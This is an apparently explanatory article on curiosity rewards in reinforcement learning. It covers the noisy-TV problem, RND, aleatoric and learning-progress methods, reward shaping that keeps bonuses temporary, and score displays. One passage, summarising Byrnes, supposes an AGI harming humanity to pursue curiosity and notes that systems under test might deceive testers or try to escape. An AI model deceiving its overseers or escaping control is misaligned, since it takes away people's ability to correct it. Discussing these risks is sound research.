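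Imagine a television with eight channels and a button that picks one at random. Each channel has probability 1/8, so every press earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With a discount rate of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 bits. Somewhere else there is a goal that gives a task reward of 1 and ends the run, and the agent needs 50 steps to reach it. From where the agent stands, the goal is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. If β is the weight on the curiosity reward, the television is worth 300β, so it wins once β exceeds about 0.002. (This ignores any curiosity reward that the agent would earn on the way to the goal.)

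With the goal 200 steps away, the threshold drops to about 0.0004. The television therefore has the biggest advantage in tasks with distant rewards, which are the ones that need a curiosity reward. Researchers usually rescale the curiosity reward during training, so these thresholds aren't practical settings.

The result is similar when the reward is squared prediction error instead of surprisal. The best single prediction for the television is the average of the eight pictures, and the mean error can't fall below the variance among them. Eight very different pictures therefore produce more reward than eight similar ones, even though both sets have an entropy of 3 bits.

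This can also happen in a world that isn't random. Burda and colleagues note that events can be just as unpredictable for the agent when its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple, or its observations leave out something important.

### A television in a maze and a doorway in a pyramid

Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their experiments on games, so they created it by putting a television into their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, whether the curiosity reward used inverse-dynamics features or random features.

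OpenAI compares a trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine, but some of the agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. This is probably because agents of this type choose their actions partly at random, so they occasionally wander away from the television and find the goal. The task reward then starts to compete with the reward for watching the television.

The noisy-TV problem also arose in Montezuma's Revenge, even though no television had been added to the game. Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that sticky actions trapped an agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the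 next observation. The agent went back and forth between two rooms and scored less than an agent with no bonus, because no model could predict whether one more step at the edge of a room would take it into the next room or leave it where it was.

Sticky actions cause uncertainty all over the game, but squared error may explain why the agent chose a doorway. Suppose the game repeats the previous action with probability 1/4, and the two possible next pictures are a distance d apart in the features that the model predicts. The smallest possible average squared error is then (1/4)(3/4)d², or about 0.19d². In the middle of a room, the two pictures differ only by a small shift in the character's position. At a doorway they show different rooms, so d is far larger and the same randomness gives the agent a much larger intrinsic reward.

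This agent behaved similarly in Pitfall! and in Private Eye, where it averaged only 33 points. In Venture, however, it scored 1,712, almost as much as the agent with RND. Prediction error can work well as a bonus in a game with no source of randomness that the agent can exploit.

### Three sources of prediction error

OpenAI traces prediction error to three sources:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
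- The thing it has to predict is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too simple for what it has to predict.

Prediction error indicates that the agent has found something new only when the error comes from a lack of examples. Randomness and an inadequate model can keep the error high forever, which causes the noisy-TV problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* adds a fourth source of error: training may fail to find the best predictor even when the model could represent it. A good remedy would remove every source except the lack of examples, and researchers have tried to do so in several ways.

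### Ignoring what the agent cannot control

Inverse-dynamics features are learned by predicting the agent's action, so they should leave out blowing leaves, which don't help with that prediction. They work much less well when the agent has a remote control for a television, as it did in the maze. A sudden change of picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the network to represent the television.

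*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2022) reports a natural example of the noisy-TV problem in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Each time the car leaves a maze at the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no task reward learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly. It also kept dropping dynamite, because it could not predict when the dynamite would explode.

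A designer can also choose by hand which features count toward novelty. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes an agent that catches randomly moving butterflies. Its novelty count uses the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not the butterflies' positions. This should make the count immune to their movement, but the experiments barely test this, because caught butterflies are not replaced and the randomness runs out within 100 steps. RND also solves both test environments using the full observation.

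### Predicting a fixed network

RND avoids randomness differently, by using a target network that never changes, so the right answer for a given observation is always the same. The predictor can also have the same design as the target, so it is able to represent that answer. OpenAI concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

That is true of the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, because both rooms soon become familiar, and it would be true of a television with eight fixed pictures. But if a television keeps showing new pictures, the predictor's error on each one can be high because the input is unfamiliar, even though the target is deterministic. Static has the same problem, since RND deals only with its unpredictability and each frame is also new.

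Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simple mazes made of small rooms. They added a noisy TV by letting one otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. RND explored well without the noise and poorly with it. They then added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and trained agents on curiosity alone. The photographs trapped both the RND agents and the inverse-dynamics agents.

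Another approach, ensemble disagreement, trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. In theory this solves the problem. Models that have seen enough static should all predict the same average grey, so their disagreement should vanish even though their predictions are always wrong. This worked in MiniGrid. In Mario and Space Invaders the ensembles were also vulnerable, and in Mario they did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that both RND and ensembles stop measuring ignorance well when the trap contains very many new states.

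### Subtracting the predicted noise

Their own method, aleatoric mapping agents (AMA), has the model predict how wrong it is going to be. One output of the network gives a predicted mean μ for the next observation, and another gives a predicted variance v. The agent receives the error that is left after subtracting the expected noise:

r_intrinsic = ‖oₜ₊₁ − μ‖² − w · Σv

The sum runs over all the numbers in the observation, and w sets how heavily predicted noise counts against the reward.

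The network could escape all blame for its errors by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. Its training prevents this. For each number in the observation, training minimises

(error²)/v + b · log v

A larger v makes the first term smaller but the second term larger. If the average squared error is 4 and b is 1, the best choice is v = 4. With w = 1, the average reward for watching the television then falls to 4 − 4 = 0. In a place that is new but not random, the model's errors should still be larger than predicted, and the agent gets rewarded for them.

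In MiniGrid, the noisy TV barely affected AMA but greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent using ordinary prediction error. In Mario and Space Invaders, AMA did much better than all the other methods when the TV was present. Without it, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better.

The method is sensitive to its settings, though. In one MiniGrid comparison with w = 1, AMA found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it when b was 0.1, but only 85 and 5 when b was 1. The formula suggests why a small b helps. The best v is the average squared error divided by b, so at b = 0.1 the network predicts ten times as much noise as there is. This makes the reward for static negative, and the researchers clipped negative rewards to zero. But overestimating the noise could also cancel the reward for something worth exploring. A designer who doesn't know what kind of noise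 the agent will meet has no obvious way to choose b.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of noise can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so the correction for noise may fail where a curiosity reward matters most.

AMA also avoided the trap in Bank Heist. One version, which received no task reward, learned that the police leave the car alone if it doesn't rob any banks, the intended aim of the game. This let it explore undisturbed for very long periods. Of its five runs, two covered the maze extremely well, two did so well and one stopped exploring.

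### Paying for improvement

A reward for learning progress, the earliest proposed solution, should pay nothing for static. Hou and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method for large observations, which they call learning progress monitoring (LPM). It works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the stored experience.
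3. A second network, the error model, learns how large the errors were before that latest round of training.
4. The agent's reward is the error that the second network expects for the old model, minus the actual error of the new one.

The intrinsic reward is r_intrinsic = E[log e_old] − log e_new. If training cuts a steady error from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Cutting it from 0.08 to 0.04 gives the same reward, because only the ratio of old to new error matters.

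Hou and colleagues use an expected error instead of directly comparing the new model with a saved copy of the old one. The direct comparison seems simpler, but they prove that it can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. They also prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This does not show that a larger reward always means more information, and it assumes that the noise follows a simple bell curve.

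The first test of LPM used pairs of handwritten digits, a task Mavor-Parker and colleagues had also used. An image of a 0 is always followed by the same image, while a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good curiosity reward should eventually be the same for both. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps, and until then they differed between the random and predictable pairs.

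In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents with LPM reached 1,434 places on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. These were the best results in both tests. Without noise, EDT did slightly better than LPM, reaching 1,276 places. EDT rewards observations that are far from anything the agent remembers from the current run.

The clearest comparison comes from MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited over five runs. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and produced random observations.

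| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, and inverse-dynamics curiosity collapsed. LPM's lead over ensembles is less certain, because its coverage with noise has a spread of 14.6 percentage points. AMA covered only a third of the regions even without noise, so its settings may not have suited this task. Without noise, four of the other methods explored more than LPM. One of these was EME, another method based on distances between states, whose coverage fell from 89.2% to 32.5% with noise.

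The Atari results support the same conclusion. When idle actions displayed random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up 'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero in the noisy version. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

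### Knowledge-seeking agents

The same problem came up in the theory of ideal agents, which assign a probability to each of a list of possible worlds and update these probabilities perfectly after every observation. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that maximise the entropy of their observations from agents that maximise the information they gain about which world they are in.

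*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals are the same if every possible world is deterministic. An agent that knew which world it was in could then predict every observation, so any surprise must come from not knowing, and H(o | θ) in the equation above is zero. If some of the possible worlds contain chance, the entropy-seeking agent can't distinguish observations that are merely random from those that teach it about its world. Laurent Orseau, who developed an agent of this type in 2011, told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

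Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain instead of entropy. They proved that the resulting agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Their main version considers every computable environment, including those that involve chance, and favours the simpler ones. It therefore cannot be run and serves as a standard for comparison.

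*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared small approximations of these agents in a grid world with a source of noise. Two entropy-seeking agents fixated on the noise and did not explore, while the agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs explored normally. This supports the theory, but the world was simple enough for the agent to list the possibilities. Agents that learn from screen images can only estimate information gain, and their estimates can fail in the ways the RND and ensemble experiments showed.

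### The alarm and the display

Even a perfectly computed curiosity reward may favour the wrong experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set aside the difficulties of learning and ask what an agent would do if it maximised its reward exactly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

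Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether the history collected by one policy could be used to imitate the history of another. An agent that inspected can imitate one that played by copying its own record of the alarm and generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent that played cannot do the reverse, because after any finite period of silence its history looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. It can only guess what inspection would have revealed, and in at least one of the two cases the guess will be wrong at least half the time. Inspection therefore gathers strictly more information.

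An agent rewarded for surprisal still chooses to play. Both choices earn 2 bits at the start, because the first observation is equally likely to be any of four symbols. Then each update of an active display earns 1 bit, because its two colours are equally likely, while a dark display earns nothing. The active display updates on every second step, so with a discount rate of 0.99 it earns about 50 bits in total. Playing also preserves the agent's uncertainty about the alarm, which makes the alarm more surprising.

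Two other well-known rewards also favour playing. A pseudo-count bonus does so whenever the agent maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more, because the active display keeps producing a wider variety of symbols. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being able to influence what it will observe, does so because the buttons control the digits.

Information gain and Brier gain, which rewards the squared change in the agent's probabilities, both favour inspection at every discount rate below 1. Both reward the agent when it learns the answer, and inspection reveals the answer immediately. If the agent sums its information gain forever without discounting, inspection has no advantage. The total is 2 bits for every policy, because an agent that only waits also becomes more and more certain.

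The comparison also has a questionable requirement, that the imitation be good in every possible world, however improbable. In the example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second and so on. After ten silent opportunities, it gives only about a 0.1% chance to a later alarm. By ordinary standards it has nearly found the answer, but Viteri and colleagues still count it as lacking the information. Someone who cares about average error could reasonably say that the player loses very little in the end, although it learns the answer later.

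Rewarding changes in belief isn't always enough either. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain correctly gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. Suppose instead that the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once moves one of sixteen possibilities from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning one bit always gives a total of 1, so learning three separately gives 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn less, because it is rewarded for each step.

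Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen with information gain or Brier gain if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and it adds up its rewards without discounting. Under these conditions, a policy that gathers strictly more information always gets a higher total reward. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, the guarantee needs further assumptions.

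They also construct a score that always prefers the more informative policy, by directly measuring how well each history can imitate the alternatives. In a study of 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version of this score led to better imitation of longer histories than Brier gain in 18 cases, equal imitation in two, and worse in two. An earlier test found no cases of improvement over Brier gain, so there is little evidence yet of a general advantage. The score is also hard to use because, even in an example with only two possible worlds, no algorithm can calculate it to arbitrary precision for every computable policy.

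## When the exploration bonus changes the final behaviour

When an agent is trained on both a task reward and an exploration bonus, the bonus can be a temporary aid that leads the agent to the task reward and then stops mattering. It can also remain part of what training maximises, so that the finished agent gives up some task reward for novelty. Designers usually want the first outcome but can get the second by accident, because the agent learns from the sum of the two rewards, which doesn't distinguish a temporary bonus from the task reward.

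### How an aid becomes a goal

An exploration bonus changes the final behaviour if the agent still receives it at the end of training and it is large enough to give a worse policy more total reward than a better one. Noise can keep the bonus from fading. So can a visit count that resets to zero in every game, because each score on the display would then count as new again.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, analysed a count-based bonus in DoorKey, a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was β/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its present square in the current run. Waiting one more step on the square adds β/(n + 1) but delays the goal, which lowers its discounted value by at most 1 − γ. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the first extra step adds 0.0125 and the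 delay loses at most 0.005. The agent gains by waiting three steps on a new square before moving on. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it never gains by waiting.

The trained agents behaved accordingly. At the weaker setting, the agent took 37.3 steps to finish when trained with the bonus and 35.9 when trained without it. At the stronger setting, it took 62 steps when trained with the bonus and never learned the task without it. So the bonus harmed the final policy most at a setting where the agent needed it to learn.

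Random network distillation (RND) can also have a lasting effect on an agent's behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, once RND agents had explored what was easy to reach, they began to linger beside dangerous moving skulls, because close escapes were still rare enough to earn an exploration bonus. Researchers call this "dancing with skulls".

### A bonus that cannot change the ranking

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

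F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes a few lines. Over a run of N steps, the discounted sum of these payments is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so everything cancels except the two ends:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in a run that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded, because the first term shrinks to zero. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

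An agent starts in state A and earns 1 for entering the final state G, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can go straight to G, for a return of 1, or go through state B, for a return of 0.9. An ordinary bonus of 0.5 for entering B would raise the return of the detour to 1.4 and make it the better choice. Now suppose the bonus instead comes from a potential function Φ, with Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.7 and Φ(G) = 0.

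| Route | Task return | Shaping payments | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to G | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| A to B to G | 0.9 | 0.43, then −0.7 | 0.43 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.7 |

Both totals are 0.2 lower than before, and the direct route's total is still higher by 0.1. The agent gets 0.43 for stepping to B but loses it when it leaves.

Such a reward can still speed up learning. If each potential equals the best return available from that state, then Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both 1. Going from A straight to G now earns 1 − 1 = 0, and going to B earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The agent can therefore tell which action is better from the immediate rewards, without waiting for the end of the run.

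The condition on the final state matters because an agent can influence where a run ends. If a time limit stops the run at B and the agent keeps B's potential, it has a reason to be at B when time runs out. Grzes (2017) fixed this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, wherever the agent is.

### Making curiosity pay itself back

Curiosity rewards aren't normally potential-based, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. A potential-based reward can't give an agent a net gain for a round trip. In the example, going from A to B and back to A earns 0.43 and then −0.52, a small loss after discounting. A count bonus is never negative, so the agent earns reward in both directions. A hand-written reward with the same fault once led an agent learning to ride a bicycle to ride in small circles, because it earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost none for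 moving away. The count bonus also depends on the agent's history, which a potential that depends only on the state can't represent.

Forbes and colleagues found a way round this. Let Uₜ be the curiosity return still to come at step t. The present bonus is Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which has the required form with −U as the potential. The leftover term causes the problem because it equals the curiosity return still to come, which depends on what the agent does next.

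Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the run, then subtracts all the earlier bonuses, each scaled up to cancel the discounting. If the agent received bonuses of 1 at each of the first two steps and γ is 0.9, PBIM subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35, at the third step. Discounted to the start, that is 1.9, the same as the discounted total of the two bonuses. At any point in the run, the bonuses still to come cancel with their share of the final subtraction. This leaves only the subtraction for bonuses the agent has already received, which its next action can't change. The proof requires each bonus to depend only on the present and the past. RND and the intrinsic curiosity module meet this requirement, but empowerment generally doesn't.

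Generalised reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back, as long as this happens exactly once and never in advance. One version does so after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the run if that comes first:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − γ⁻ᴰFₜ₋D

GRM with no delay removes the bonus, and with the longest delay it becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

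The delay determines how long the agent can be misled. With a short delay, the agent soon learns that the bonus is worthless and may stop exploring too early. A longer delay lets the bonus guide the agent for longer, but the agent may learn that the ends of runs are bad. In DoorKey, a delay of ten steps worked best overall. At the stronger setting, it cut the route from 62 steps to 38, and the agent learned about five times faster than with the plain bonus. PBIM without a correction for the average bonus never learned the task there.

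In long games, the penalty that cancels an earlier bonus can be far larger than the bonus itself. With γ = 0.99, it is about 23,000 times as large after a thousand steps. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge with RND. PBIM never scored, though each version was run only once. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but still scored significantly less than plain RND. The guarantee concerns which policy is optimal under the reward, and an agent may never get near that policy.

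### What bonuses did to behaviour in MiniGrid

Most studies of bonuses report only scores, and many use tasks that an agent can't learn without a bonus, so there is no agent that learned from the task reward alone to compare behaviour with. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025) mostly uses MiniGrid mazes that an agent can learn without a bonus. It tests the 1/√N count bonus (State Count), the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) and Max Entropy, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random.

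The experiments compared agents trained with each bonus, with and without GRM, to agents trained with no bonus. Each combination had ten runs of about 2 million steps.

The effect on task reward varied by maze. In the small DoorKey maze, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while State Count and ICM learned faster and more reliably. In a DoorKey maze of 16 by 16 squares, only State Count succeeded, in four runs on its own and in six with GRM. In FourRooms, where the goal and starting point change, every method except Max Entropy with GRM earned less than agents without a bonus, and no method covered noticeably more of the maze.

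The researchers measured behaviour by recording how often each trained agent stood on each square and adding up the differences from the agent without a bonus. This total, called the policy divergence, is 0 if the two agents stood on every square equally often and 2 if they had no square in common. The table gives the divergence without GRM and then with it.

| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
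|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the baseline in only five of twelve cases. The baseline agents weren't playing optimally either, so differing from them doesn't always mean playing worse. In the empty room, the agent trained using Max Entropy with GRM had a divergence of 0.78 but followed the best route, along the top wall and down the side. In RedBlueDoors, where the task is to open a red door and then a blue one, the agent trained with Max Entropy alone learned to ignore the blue door. GRM partly corrected this, though the agent moved erratically.

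The divergences are also hard to attribute to the bonuses, because the study doesn't report how much two agents trained without a bonus differ. In RedBlueDoors, Max Entropy and ICM had a weight of 0.000001 and showed divergences of 0.99 and 0.77. A tiny bonus can steer an agent that hasn't yet found any reward, but some of the divergence may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also tuned the weight separately for each method. In FourRooms, State Count had a weight of 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it, so that comparison changes both the weight and the use of GRM.

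Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses helped in most of their mazes and that GRM, despite its guarantee, produced behaviour that differed from the baseline in short training runs. They found that the bonus had made the final policy worse for some agents and better for others.

### Other ways to keep a bonus temporary

The most direct way to keep the bonus from changing the final behaviour is to lower its weight, β, to zero on a schedule. Once β reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the original ranking of policies applies again. But the agent also loses its incentive to explore, even if it hasn't finished exploring. In the 2025 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues reduced the bonus steadily to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered.

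RND's separate value estimates for the two rewards don't by themselves stop the bonus from changing the final behaviour, because the agent still acts on their sum. ADOPS, a method from the same 2025 study, uses the separate estimates to correct the bonus. If the task estimate rates an action as worse than the policy's usual performance, ADOPS lowers the bonus enough that the action still rates as worse with the bonus included. If the action is at least as good as usual, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it so. Unlike GRM, ADOPS lets the agent keep some of the curiosity reward it earns.

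The proof assumes accurate estimates, but the estimates are poor early in training. A version that phased in the correction did best and was the only one reported as significantly better than plain RND over 20 runs (p = 0.038). It is the only method here with both a proof and a better score than an uncorrected bonus in a hard game, although the evidence comes from a single game.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) turned the requirement into a constraint. Its method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Caron and colleagues point out that the usual weighted sum can be read as the reverse, maximising task reward among policies that collect at least a certain amount of curiosity reward. On that reading, the usual method requires exploration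 even when it reduces task reward, whereas EIPO allows exploration only when it doesn't.

Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. The exploring policy learns from

r = (1 + λ) · r_task + r_intrinsic

When it earns less task reward than the second policy, λ rises and the task counts for more. When it earns more, λ falls.

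Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games with RND as the bonus. They estimated the probability that a run with each method would beat a run without any bonus, which was 0.49 for plain RND and 0.65 for EIPO. In most games λ rose during training, as a fixed schedule would assume. But in Carnival it fell near the end, when a schedule would have been withdrawing the bonus, and the score jumped.

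In the games where RND helps most, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, with a very wide margin of error, so there is no sign that EIPO explores less. A rival method that also trained two policies and kept them similar, but lacked EIPO's constraint, lost nearly all of RND's advantage in those games. EIPO's guarantee is only approximate, because matching the second policy shows little if that policy is stuck. The gains were also less consistent when ICM replaced RND.

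A bonus for information gain needs no schedule or second policy, because it is guaranteed to fade. Caron and colleagues recommend such bonuses partly because a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy away from the best solution. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and in a large environment training may end long before the agent runs out of things to learn. Until then, the bonus rewards knowledge unrelated to the task as much as knowledge that is relevant to it.

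All these guarantees are harder to maintain in large learners than they were to prove for simple ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when they still hold under features of modern training such as stored experience, learned value estimates and rescaled rewards. How fast a bonus can change without destabilising the learner remains unresolved.

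### Whether a capable agent needs a curiosity drive

In *The Technical Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) raises the same conflict for "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is AI with broadly human-like abilities that would learn from a reward function written by its programmers, much as people learn under the influence of innate drives. Such a system may need a built-in curiosity drive to become capable at all, but it may then satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about more. Byrnes's extreme example is an AGI so interested in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for computers that calculate them.

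Byrnes doesn't consider this the hardest part of the problem, because programmers could probably switch the drive off once the system is intelligent enough, and doing so should eventually improve its abilities. The difficulty is choosing when to switch it off, which might take trial and error, as choosing β does now. The systems in those trials might be deceiving their testers or trying to escape.

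One objection to a curiosity drive is that it isn't necessary. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an agent can investigate things because the answers are useful, without valuing discovery for its own sake. Similarly, a chess program rewarded only for winning learns to protect its queen. A commenter on the post adds that curiosity should emerge from ordinary training on the task reward, like any other ability.

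This objection is convincing for an agent that already understands its situation, and Byrnes accepts this, since he expects the drive to become unnecessary. It is weaker for an agent at the start of training, because the maze agents that never reached their goal without a bonus had no task reward from which useful curiosity could emerge. A system that first learns by imitating people might avoid that stage, but Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models mainly to such imitation and argues that brain-like AGI would work differently. The disagreement is therefore largely about how future systems will learn, which experiments on small mazes can't settle.

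The post on curiosity also rejects the more hopeful idea that a curious AI would keep people around because they are interesting, since this would not be the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

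## How a displayed score can steer an agent that is never told the score

The agents in the previous section learned from a task reward and a bonus together. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, and many of them raised the game's score without receiving it as a reward. This may be partly because new digits on the scoreboard can produce a curiosity reward.

### Four conditions

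Yura Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI say that a change in score rewards such an agent only if the game displays the score and the change is hard to predict. Most curiosity rewards use an encoded version of the picture, so the encoding also has to preserve the digits. And if the agent's actions make no difference to the digits, they can't favour one action over another. A displayed score can therefore steer a purely curious agent only if:

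- the display is in the agent's input;
- the feature encoding preserves it;
- its changes are hard to predict;
- its changes depend on what the agent does.

Burda and colleagues shrank the whole screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so their agents' input included any scoreboard. Weitkamp and colleagues used preprocessing that removed the score, so it would have failed the first condition in most games.

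Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much information survives encoding in 22 games. They froze an encoder and trained linear classifiers to read facts about the game from its output. With a random encoder, the classifiers averaged 0.58 on scores, clocks, lives and similar displays, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.13, and an encoder trained for the task scored 0.91. The random encoder did much worse on the positions of the player's character (0.31) and of small objects such as balls (0.19). Random features therefore seem to preserve a scoreboard better than a ball. However, Anand and colleagues used full-size images, and shrinking them could blur the digits.

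Inverse-dynamics features are less likely to include the score, because a score that changes long after the action that caused the change helps little in identifying the agent's latest action.

How hard a change is to predict depends partly on its timing. Michaud and colleagues found that Breakout's score display lags by one step, so a model could predict the new digits from the brick that has just vanished. Seaquest has no such delay, so the model has to predict the hit itself.

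Even when the agent can change the digits, it may not have to play well to do so. In Pong, the display changes whichever side wins the point, so an agent could get new digits by losing points. A display steers the agent towards a higher score only if scoring is the main way to change the display.

### A three-digit counter

Suppose a game shows a counter that starts at 000 and goes up by 1 each time the agent hits a target. The encoding represents each digit as ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for the digit shown and 0 everywhere else. If the forward model predicts the wrong digit, the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

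At first the model predicts that the counter will stay the same, since it does on most steps. When the counter goes from 041 to 042, the agent therefore gets a curiosity reward of 2. Going from 049 to 050 changes two digits and earns 4, and going from 099 to 100 changes three and earns 6. A miss earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to hit targets.

This reason disappears before the reward does. Once the model has learned what a hit does to the counter, it only has to predict whether the next shot will hit. If it gives a hit a probability p, its best prediction puts p on the new digit and 1 − p on the old one. When only the last digit is due to change, the rewards are

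hit: 2(1 − p)²  miss: 2p²

With p = 0.5, a hit and a miss both earn 0.5. With p = 0.9, a hit earns 0.02 and a miss earns 1.62, because the miss is now more surprising. The average reward is 2p(1 − p), which is highest for shots that hit half the time. At this stage the counter encourages the agent to take uncertain shots, whether or not they hit. Once the model can predict from the picture where each shot will land, hits and misses both earn nothing.

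Rarer changes to the score stay surprising for longer because the model has fewer examples to learn from. As the counter goes from 000 to 999, the last digit changes 999 times, the middle digit 99 times and the first digit only 9 times. An agent that passes its previous best of 399 also sees a 4 in the first position for the first time. Record scores can therefore bring intrinsic reward for a while after ordinary hits have become predictable.

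Other things on the screen also produce curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues divided this reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted total varied. If the whole game becomes predictable, this rescaling magnifies the small prediction errors that remain, but if something other than the counter stays surprising, the agent will pursue that instead. A plain counter could therefore help an agent start scoring, but would not be enough to keep it scoring.

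### The Bowling scoreboard

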